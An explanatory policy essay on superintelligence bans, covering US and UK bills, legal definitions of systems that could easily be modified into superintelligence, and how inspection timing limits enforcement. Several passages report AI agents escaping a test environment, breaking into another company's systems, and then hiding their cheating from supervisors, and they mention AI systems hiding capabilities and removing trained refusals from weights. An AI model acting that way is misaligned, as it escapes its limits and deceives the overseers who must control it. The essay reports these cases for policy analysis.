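# AI systems that could quickly or secretly become superintelligent: legal definition, verification and near misses

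## Superintelligence bans and how AI models change after training

A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that forbids building or running artificial intelligence far more capable than humans. No country appears to have enacted one, but legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills in September 2026.

A ban on superintelligence that covers only finished systems would allow a laboratory to come within weeks of building one. Suppose a country passes such a ban, and a laboratory there has a model that falls below the legal threshold on every test the regulator runs. Its engineers have worked out from smaller experiments that three more weeks of training, on computers the laboratory already has, would take the model over the threshold. The laboratory is still within the law. If the engineers start training on the Monday after an inspection, the laboratory will have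 a superintelligence within the month, even though the inspector's report was accurate when she signed it.

### Superintelligence and human-level AI

Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as research, programming, planning and persuasion. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) does not qualify either, because the term usually refers to a system with roughly human ability across all cognitive fields. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues write that AGI would probably come first. They would still stop development before AGI, because a system able to automate AI research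 might produce something substantially superhuman within months or a few years.

Definitions of superintelligence vary in how wide a range of tasks they cover and how large a lead over humans they require. The background note to the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call for a ban, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only that a system outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, by any margin. A system slightly better than everyone at 70 per cent of mental work, and poor at the rest, would meet the second definition but not the first, so the choice between them in a statute would determine who breaks the law. Drafters also cannot count on judges to interpret an unclear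 term as a specialist would, because courts in many jurisdictions read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, according to the literature review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*. The same review found 101 definitions for 69 terms for advanced AI.

### How a model gains ability after its first training

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to process text. The program converts the text to numbers, combines these with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights at hundreds of billions to trillions. An automated training process sets the weights, and anyone who has them and enough computers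 can train the model further.

Pre-training is the first large training run. Developers start with random weights and feed the network text from a collection of trillions of tokens. At each position, the network assigns some probability *p* to the token that comes next, and its error is −ln *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1. The training procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions, the network predicts text well, which requires learning a good deal about subjects such as chemistry and contract law. Developers track its progress using perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average error. A network that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely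 tokens each time.

Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that the computers carry out. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total FLOP, N the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the text passes through, and in about four more operations when the procedure works back from the error. A model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, Scher and colleagues give roughly 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, two models with freely downloadable weights.

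A FLOP count measures how much arithmetic went into a model, but not how capable the model is. Scher and colleagues stress that the same amount of computation yields a more capable model each year as algorithms and data improve. Regulators faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

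Post-training covers any training after that first run. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as model answers to legal questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts (often a program that checks a sum or runs code), and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This can reward a way of solving problems that appears nowhere in the original text. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made R1 largely by reinforcement learning on its own pre-trained model. After post-training, the file of weights can have the same size and layout as before, but the model may perform quite differently on hard problems.

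Developers can also change the software around a model without changing its weights. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory or a working procedure. If asked to find the error in a company's accounts, a bare model can only comment on figures that someone pastes into the conversation. Inside a scaffold, the same model can write a command to open the files, and the software runs the command and returns the result. The model can then run a calculation, get an error message, correct its code and try again, saving notes as it works. People usually call a model working in such a loop an agent.

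The remaining way to improve a model after training is to use more computation when running it, a stage engineers call inference. Generating one token takes about 2 × N operations, so a model that writes ten times as much intermediate working before it answers uses about ten times the arithmetic, and none of this adds to its training FLOP. Users can also run many attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that solves a certain kind of problem 5 per cent of the time would therefore produce at least one solution in 50 attempts about 92 per cent of the time. The formula overstates how well real systems do, because attempts by one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Extra attempts also help only where somebody can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is fairly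 often possible for mathematics with checkable proofs but mostly not for business strategy.

AI companies work on all of these at once. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) lists reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference as the technical groups dedicated to pushing the frontier at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. How much each lever adds is an empirical question with its own body of measurements, but how each one works already matters for a ban. The laboratory in the hypothetical case used post-training, which takes a substantial number of chips and some weeks. If a better scaffold had been enough, a few programmers could have written it in an ordinary office, and an inspector who compared the weights before and after would have found them identical.

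Someone other than the laboratory could also do it. Weights are a file, and a thief who copies the file gets the benefit of the whole pre-training run and can start from there. This is one reason companies guard them. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, partly to make weights harder to steal.

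### The calls for a ban

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, organised the statement on superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing it until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's release on 22 October 2025. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time of Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as political figures from the right and left, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

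The signatories describe what they signed differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "global ban". Both readings fit the text, since a prohibition that can be lifted is still a prohibition until then. The harder problem for a legislator is that the two conditions concern only when the prohibition ends. The text describes what is prohibited only as "development of superintelligence". The three-week training run in the hypothetical case would surely count as development, but it is much less clear whether the model on the laboratory's servers the week before would count.

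Bills to ban superintelligence followed within a year. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced one in the US Senate on 23 September 2026 (S. 5493), and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version the next day (H.R. 10538). Both went to committee and neither has become law, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The sponsors pair the permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI, which under the House bill would also cover modifying and fine-tuning existing systems. The proposal was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If the bills don't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

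In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). Private members' bills like this one seldom become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance without government backing.

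Other legislators prefer to regulate frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, through testing and government power to block dangerous releases. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious US proposals of this kind in early December. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal body require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

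In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman would let the limits rise as safety measures improve and human abilities grow, which falls short of the prohibition that the 2025 signatories wanted. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI thinks perplexity, alongside other evaluations, is the most promising basis for setting thresholds. Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number that companies already compute. However, it measures how well the network predicts text, which a new scaffold doesn't change, so a threshold would have to rely on the other evaluations to catch gains from scaffolding.

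### AI at the end of 2026

OpenAI released a model called Astra in September 2026, and the company's president, Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Brockman was judging his own company's product, and his claim was about human-level ability, not superintelligence. There is firmer evidence that agents can now do serious damage without anyone intending it. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI suspended the training and testing of its strongest models to work on safety and security, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic then postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend), though its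 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Six weeks is a long delay in an industry where, by Amodei's account, only a few months often separate the leading US companies. Progress may also be speeding up. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's were advancing about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*. That report is second-hand and does not explain how METR measured the rate.

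It is still unclear how far away superintelligence is. Hardin's press release cites leading experts who expect it in less than ten years. Axios describes critics who regard the warnings of catastrophe as another form of hype for the industry and would rather see attention go to AI's effects on people now. Researchers also disagree about whether the present method, which trains ever larger networks on text and graded tasks, can produce superintelligence without new ideas. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt because they think the danger may be close, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The engineers in the hypothetical case confidently forecast three weeks, but no real laboratory has shown that it can know this. In November 2025, the British government said that there is "considerable debate and uncertainty" about both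 AGI and superintelligence, and that the possibility of either "must be taken seriously" (written answer by Baroness Lloyd of Effra, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

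## What makes a system convertible into superintelligence

A convertible system is one that is not superintelligent but that someone could make superintelligent with a small, hidden or fast modification. The laboratory three weeks from the threshold has such a system. Since 2023, American officials and legislators have written three texts that cover what an AI system could become as well as what it does now. Each relies on the word "easily", and none is in force.

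### Three American definitions

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of weights and a wide range of uses, and performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also met the performance criterion if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" such performance. The order's examples of these tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

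A model still met the order's definition even if its developer had added technical protections to keep users from its dangerous abilities, so a company could not avoid the definition by training its model to refuse requests. The consequences were fairly mild. Developers mainly had to report to the government on training, security and test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

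Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal applied the same idea to superintelligence in September 2025. Their bill, S. 2938, defines it as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics, according to the archived copy in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The AI must enable a device or software to work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended settings, to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. A system that beats every human at research but cannot change itself lacks the last characteristic, so it counts only if someone could easily add it.

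S. 2938 uses its definition of superintelligence to guide a testing programme at the Department of Energy, not to ban such systems. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems might become superintelligent, and would draft options for preventing or managing this, including nationalisation. Anyone deploying a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier calculation took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a sixteenth of that threshold, so the programme would not cover it, however easily its owner could improve it.

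*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticizes the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. The bill would, however, let the Secretary of Energy request weights, code and training data from anyone who has taken steps to start a large enough training run, though the secretary would have to know about the run first.

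The third text is a one-page summary of a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar that would actually ban superintelligence. The sponsors had only this summary on 3 September 2026, when *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, still described the bill as "forthcoming legislation". The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It also covers any system with sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The words about modification apply only to the first half, so the definition would exclude a system that someone could easily make capable of overthrowing a government but that had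 no prospect of matching humans broadly.

The sponsors published the bill's text when they introduced it later that month. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill keeps the two-part definition, the first part of which covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes the sponsors' wording that day as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions are narrower than the one-page summary, which also included systems that only match humans. Under the summary's wording, OpenAI's Astra might already have been illegal if Brockman was right that it could qualify as AGI.

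Neither account of the September bill mentions systems that someone could easily modify. Both accounts are short descriptions of a long text, so the bill may still include such a clause, and a lawyer would need to check its definitions section. The bill may also cover convertible systems under a different provision. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign in the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which is weaker than a ban.

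### What "easily" leaves open

None of the three definitions specifies who would modify the system. If a company keeps a model's weights on its own servers, a customer can only send the model text, but the company's engineers can retrain it. So can a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights, and it would do so without the company's safety staff. The safeguards sentence in the executive order suggests that its drafters had end users at least partly in mind. Nothing in S. 2938 or the Sanders-Casar summary suggests this.

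The definitions also don't say how much an easy change can cost. A company that spends billions on computers each year can easily afford a $50 million training run, but most universities can't. The definitions set no time limit either, so a change that requires little work but takes two years could count as easy. S. 2938 adds a second vague term by treating anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as its developer. A change can be both easy to make and substantial in its effects, and the bill doesn't explain how the two terms relate.

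The word "modified" is also ambiguous. It plainly covers further training, but it may not cover adding a scaffold, running the model for longer, or running more copies, because none of these changes the weights. A court could reasonably hold that someone who writes new software around a model has not modified it.

This vagueness matters much more in a criminal ban than in S. 2938, where the definition mostly determines what officials study. The Sanders-Casar bill would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for certain people who violate it recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. If that ban used the word "easily", a researcher who downloaded a public model might commit a serious crime without knowing how little work it would take to make the model superintelligent. American courts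 can also refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to understand.

Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, so its drafters could revise the definition. Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Like Sanders's bill, the British bill and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues depend on a judgement about how close to superintelligence a developer may come.

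### Cost, secrecy and speed

Drafters could replace "easily" with three separate tests. A conversion is trivial if it takes little money and skill. It is covert if the authorities would probably not detect it before it was finished. It is rapid if the system would become superintelligent soon after the decision to convert it.

A conversion can meet any one of these three tests without meeting the other two. People often treat the tests as one because the first examples they think of, such as a programmer changing one setting on a laptop, meet all three.

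A conversion can be trivial without being covert or rapid. For example, a model might improve by learning from live conversations with the public, using a feature that the developer already built. Its owner only has to switch the feature on, which costs almost nothing and requires no expertise. But the model then takes a year to become superintelligent, and millions of users notice it getting better every week.

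A government might instead build a hidden data centre, recruit several hundred specialists and spend two years and $2 billion improving a model it has stolen. If nobody outside the project knows about it, the conversion is covert, though slow and expensive.

A conversion can be rapid without being secret. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips in a data centre where government inspectors work around the clock, and its engineers need four days of training on all of them to convert their model. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the training would cost 100,000 × 96 × $3, or about $29 million. The work would also need some of the best engineers in the industry. The inspectors would know within minutes that the run had started, but they might still fail to stop it if their superiors needed a week to authorise cutting the power.

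Whether a conversion is covert depends as much on the authorities as on the system. If a laboratory needs three weeks to convert its system and inspectors visit every 30 days, a conversion that starts on a random day has a 70 per cent chance (21 ÷ 30) of overlapping with a visit. If the engineers know the schedule and start the same conversion just after a visit, the chance drops to zero.

A company may hide a conversion from the government, or an employee may hide it from the company. An AI system may also hide its true capabilities from its designers or operators, which S. 2938 includes in its definition of "scheming behavior". Companies do not always notice what their systems are doing. The sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill, who were campaigning for a ban, stated in their 3 September release that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach by its own agents. The breach was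 not a conversion, but if their figure is right, a rapid conversion could finish before even the developer knew of it.

### A formal definition

A formal definition makes it easier to see what a statute has to specify. Let *s* be a system and *S* the set of all systems that are superintelligent under whichever definition the law adopts. A modification *m* changes *s* into a new system, *m*(*s*). Carrying it out takes an amount of money *c*(*m*), computation *f*(*m*) in FLOP, skill *k*(*m*) and time *t*(*m*). The law sets a maximum for each, written *c\**, *f\**, *k\** and *t\**. Then *s* is convertible if it is not in *S* and there is at least one modification *m* for which

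*m*(*s*) is in *S*, and *c*(*m*) ≤ *c\**, *f*(*m*) ≤ *f\**, *k*(*m*) ≤ *k\** and *t*(*m*) ≤ *t\**.

In words, some modification within a fixed budget of money, computation, skill and time would produce a superintelligent system.

Suppose a law sets the budget at $20 million, 10²⁴ FLOP, 20 experienced engineers and 60 days. The laboratory's run would use 1,000 chips for 21 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and at $3 per chip-hour it costs about $1.5 million. With a team of 12, the run is within all four limits, so the laboratory's model is convertible.

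A single modification has to stay within every limit. Under a law that requires conversion to be both cheap and quick, a model would not count as convertible if the laboratory could only convert it cheaply in a year or expensively in a week. Skill is the hardest of the four limits to measure. A statute could use the size and experience of the team, but a few people who know an unpublished technique may achieve more than a hundred competent engineers who don't know it.

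The definition also has to specify whose costs count toward the budget. The same modification may cost a company $1.5 million and an outsider $500 million, because the company already has the training data, software and staff. A sensible rule would count the costs of whoever holds the system or could realistically obtain it. That includes everyone if anyone can download the weights, but only the company and perhaps a capable thief if the weights are on a well-guarded server.

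The definition should cover only systems that bring their owner closer to superintelligence, so the maximum modification budget must be well below the cost of training a superintelligence from scratch. If the budget exceeded that cost, every system would be convertible, because its owner could "modify" it by discarding it and training a superintelligence instead. For example, if training costs $5 billion and the budget is $10 billion, even a spreadsheet program would qualify.

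That cost is likely to fall as researchers find better methods. If it fell by a factor of three every year, a $5 billion project would cost $20 million after just over five years, and a budget fixed at $20 million would then cover everything. The cost of converting a particular system would fall as well. A stored model could become convertible without being changed, because someone else published a better way to train it. A law with criminal penalties would need to give owners notice and time to respond when this happens.

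Breaking a conversion into small steps should not help anyone evade the law. If turning a model into a superintelligence would take ten changes at $5 million each, the total is $50 million, and the model starts outside a $20 million budget. After six changes, the remaining four cost $20 million, so the model is within the budget. Drafters should also avoid restricting every system that someone could turn into a convertible one, because the same reasoning would then apply to the system before that, and so on back to an empty computer.

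The hardest part of the definition to apply is the phrase "at least one modification". Proving that a system is convertible requires finding a modification that works, and the surest way to confirm that it works is to carry it out, which creates the superintelligence the law forbids. To prove that a system is not convertible, someone would have to rule out every possible modification within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. In practice, an authority could only estimate the probability that a suitable modification exists, so the law would have to state how high that probability must be before any restriction applies.

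### Whether the tests should be alternatives

If a system had to meet all three tests, the law would miss some of the most worrying cases. It would not cover the three-week laboratory, even if the laboratory could work in complete secrecy, because a conversion that needs a thousand chips and a team of specialists isn't trivial. The laboratories closest to superintelligence are likely to be large and well funded, so requiring conversion to be cheap and simple would favour the companies that a ban most needs to cover.

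Making each test sufficient by itself would make the definition too broad. A rule based only on secrecy would cover nearly every capable model, because almost any of them could be the starting point for a secret ten-year government project. A rule based only on speed would cover a system that inspectors could switch off in an hour.

A better approach is to set an overall budget for modifications, which excludes remote possibilities such as the ten-year project, and then compare conversion time with response time. Response time is how long an authority needs to detect a conversion, decide what to do and stop it. A modification within the budget should count if it would convert the system before the authority could stop it.

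On this approach, a conversion need only be covert or rapid, not both, since either can allow it to finish before the authority stops it. Suppose the authority needs 14 days to detect the three-week run, five to decide and one to cut the power. It stops the run on day 20, a day before the end. If the laboratory hides the run well enough to delay detection until day 40, the run finishes long before the authority detects it. In the data centre with inspectors on site, detection is immediate, but the four-day run finishes before the authority completes its five days of deliberation.

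The cost of a conversion and the skill it requires mostly affect how many people could try it. If only one company can convert a system, the authority can concentrate on that company. If 200 organisations hold copies and each has a 1 per cent chance of attempting a conversion in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Rules should therefore be stricter for a cheap and easy conversion, even if it is fairly slow, because the authority has to catch every attempt.

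One objection is that a model's legality would then depend on how competent the regulator is. A company's model could become illegal, without the company changing anything, because the government had dismissed half its inspectors. This is a defect in a criminal law, which should let people know in advance what it forbids. Legislators could avoid it by writing a fixed response time into the statute, such as 30 days, and reviewing the figure every year. The figure would sometimes be wrong, but companies could plan around it.

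### Hard cases

If a model's weights already contain superhuman ability and a filter blocks the answers, the model is already superintelligent rather than convertible, and the filter only controls who can use the ability. The executive order's sentence on safeguards handled the equivalent problem for dangerous models. S. 2938 has no such sentence, and a filtered model may not "exhibit" the ability, but the bill's words on easy modification would cover the model if the filter is easy to remove. The company might only have to change a line in a settings file. Customers usually can't do this, but people who download a model's weights can often remove its trained refusals with a little more training.

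The distinction would also matter when a regulator orders a repair. According to Tom's Guide, the department in the Sanders-Casar bill could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected or made inoperative. Sanders and Casar's summary says the department would also supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". A company that responds by training its model to decline certain requests has hidden the ability without removing it, and anyone who has the weights may be able to recover it.

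A model that lacks only a scaffold can meet all three tests if the scaffold takes only days to write. S. 2938 covers this case, perhaps better than intended. The characteristics in its definition concern what the AI can "enable a device or software" to do, and a scaffold is software, so a model that would let the right scaffold outperform humans arguably satisfies the definition without any modification.

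However, somebody has to find the right scaffold first. Suppose two engineers need a week to write and test a design, and each design has a 2 per cent chance of working. They would need 50 attempts on average, which is nearly a year. Fifty such teams working in parallel would have a 64 per cent chance of finding a working design in the first week, if their chances were independent. Conversion cost and time should therefore include the whole search, including failed attempts. Once someone publishes a working design, nobody else has to search for one, and the model becomes trivially convertible for everyone who holds it.

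Many copies of one model can also work together. Copying the weights is cheap, but running the copies takes chips, and a company that has just trained a model usually has plenty. If a cluster trains the model in *T* seconds and each copy writes *r* tokens per second, the earlier estimates for training (6*ND* operations) and inference (2*N* per token) imply that the same cluster could run

6*ND* ÷ (*T* × 2*N* × *r*) = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *r*)

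copies at once. The number of weights cancels out. For 15 trillion tokens of training text, a 90-day run and copies that write 50 tokens per second, this gives about 116,000 copies. The real number would be smaller, because chips usually do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train.

Whether 100,000 copies of a human-level model would amount to a superintelligence depends on the task and on which humans they are compared with. The copies could read every paper in a scientific field in an afternoon, but if none can find the key idea in a proof, having more of them may not help. A corporation with 100,000 employees does things that no individual can, yet nobody calls it superintelligent. The texts refer to "human cognitive performance" without explaining whether this means one expert, the best expert in each field or a large organisation. A legislator who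 wants to cover groups of copies should define the system as everything that one operator runs for a common purpose, and should specify the human comparison. Otherwise a company could argue that each copy is legal and that the law does not cover the group.

Two lawful systems may be dangerous in combination. Suppose one solves research problems correctly 5 per cent of the time, but can't identify which of its solutions are right. The other can't propose anything useful, but reliably recognises a correct solution. Given 50 independent attempts at a problem, the first would usually produce at least one correct solution, and the second could pick it out. Together they might greatly exceed humans at research, although neither does alone.

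By the formal definition, each system is convertible for anyone who can cheaply obtain the other. Punishing the owner of the first because a stranger later released the second would make little sense. The law should probably restrict whoever brings the two under common control, and regulators would need to test new models alongside what is already available. S. 2938 allows for this because it defines superintelligence as "artificial intelligence", which it treats as a kind of technology. The Sanders-Casar summary refers to "an artificial intelligence system", which fits a pair of separately owned models less well.

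Developers save checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals during training, so that they can resume after a fault. If the finished model would be superintelligent, a late checkpoint is convertible, and resuming the run requires little skill. A limit on the remaining computation makes clear which checkpoints count. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a checkpoint from a run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP counts once the run is about 84 per cent complete. Without such a limit, a company could stop training just short of the threshold and keep the checkpoint indefinitely. The rule's weakness is that it works only if someone can predict what the finished model would be able to do.

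A paper that describes how to train a superintelligence does not convert any system by itself, but it reduces the resources needed to convert every suitable model in the world. If it reduces the resources needed to start from scratch below the legal budget, the definition no longer distinguishes between systems. S. 2938 could conceivably cover a method, because it defines AI as "technology that enables a device or software" to do certain things, though that reading seems strained. A legislature could regulate dangerous methods more clearly under separate rules, which would have to address freedom of speech and scientific publication in a way that rules on possessing a model do not.

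Finally, a system may be able to improve itself. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that his bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. In the sponsors' release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he described the capability to be halted as "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". Roll Call reported a broader phrase, about a system's capacity to modify its own functions. Many ordinary agents can already rewrite their own notes and some of the programs they use, so a ban on any self-modification would cover products that are far from superintelligence.

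The formal definition has to include the system itself among those who might carry out the modification. Conversion may then require almost no human skill, and there may be no human decision from which to measure the conversion time. A workable rule would measure it from when the system gains access to what it needs, such as its own weights and enough chips to retrain them. Giving it that access may take an administrator a few minutes.

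How long the conversion would take depends on whether each round of improvement speeds up the next. If the first round takes eight weeks and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total stays below 8 + 4 + 2 + … = 16 weeks, however many rounds there are. If the rounds don't get shorter, ten of them take 80 weeks. In general, if each round takes a fraction *q* of the previous round's time, and *q* is less than 1, the total stays below the first round's time divided by 1 − *q*. Better AI researchers would tend to lower *q*, while harder problems and the wait for chips and experiments would tend to raise it. If a system needed ten rounds to reach superintelligence, a regulator who assumed a *q* of one half would treat it as rapidly convertible, but with a *q* of 1 would expect to have well over a year to intervene.

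## The argument for treating convertible systems as superintelligent

A law could treat a convertible system as superintelligent before anyone converts it. Lawyers call this a deeming rule, because the law deems one thing to be another. The Sanders-Casar summary did this with the words "can easily be modified", which would have made a convertible model as illegal as a finished superintelligence. The case for such a rule has four premises and a conclusion:

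1. A ban on superintelligence aims to prevent one from existing, rather than to punish people for having built it.
2. The harm from a finished superintelligence may be impossible to reverse.
3. An authority can prevent only what it can stop in time.
4. A convertible system can become superintelligent faster than the authority can respond.
5. The law must therefore act on the convertible system itself, before anyone starts to convert it.

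### The timing condition

Premises 3 and 4 compare two lengths of time. A ban on finished systems alone is enforceable only if

conversion time > detection time + decision time + intervention time.

The right-hand side is the response time. Nuclear inspectors plan their visits around a similar comparison.

In a hypothetical country, inspectors visit every laboratory once every 90 days. The authority needs seven days to decide how to respond to a violation and three more to act. One laboratory needs 21 days to convert its model into a superintelligence. If its engineers start just after a visit, the inspectors find out on day 90 and the authority acts on day 100. By then the laboratory has had a superintelligence for 79 days.

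The authority does little better if the engineers start on a random day. Inspectors can stop the run only if they find it within the first 11 days, and the chance that a visit falls in that period is 11 ÷ 90, or 12 per cent. There is an 11 per cent chance that they arrive between day 11 and day 21, when they would see the conversion in progress but be too late to stop it. In the remaining 77 per cent of cases, nobody visits during the run.

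The authority could solve this problem without restricting the model. If inspectors came every ten days, the response time would be at most 20 days, one day less than the conversion takes. If they could order a shutdown on the spot, without the seven days of deliberation, a visit every 17 days would be enough. Both schedules are sufficient only if inspectors always recognise a conversion when they see one. If they recognise it only 80 per cent of the time, the ten-day schedule gives them one visit early enough to stop the conversion, and an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Visits every five days give them two such visits, and a 96 per cent chance if the probability of recognising the conversion is independent at each visit.

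The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because when conversion is faster than response, a legislature can speed up the response or slow down the conversion (for example by limiting how many chips the laboratory controls) instead of restricting the system. It has to restrict the system only where those two options are impossible or cost too much.

A ban can still fail if the timing condition is met. Suppose inspectors come every ten days and the authority cuts the power on day 20. The laboratory would then have a checkpoint that is one day of training away from superintelligence. Under a law that covers only finished systems, the laboratory can keep the checkpoint, and its next attempt will take one day instead of three weeks, which is too fast for the authority to stop. Even an authority that acts very quickly therefore needs some power over systems that are not yet superintelligent,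 at least after it has interrupted a conversion.

### Whether the harm would be irreversible

Supporters of a ban accept the first premise. According to Roll Call, Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let AI companies build more advanced products if their leaders admit they are losing control. Opponents often reject the premise. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on AI's social and economic impact at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that governments should limit how people use AI rather than which systems may exist. If he is right, a system's convertibility hardly matters, because the superintelligent system it could become would also be legal.

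Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, defends the second premise in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). He writes that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Leading AI scientists can offer no such reassurance about superintelligence, and warn that they know of no technical means to control it. Browne also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons understates the danger, because a bomb cannot copy or improve itself, or resist being shut down.

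Kaplan replies that computers have no goals except those people give them, so a superintelligence would wait for instructions. His example is the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which he discussed a day after it made the news. OpenAI had switched off safeguards and told its system to attempt advanced attacks, and the system, he writes, finished its assigned task and reported the results. But by September Axios was reporting that the agents had tried to hide their cheating and had acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. That behavior is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's claim. The breach doesn't show that the harm from a superintelligence would be irreversible, though, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and both companies repaired the flaws.

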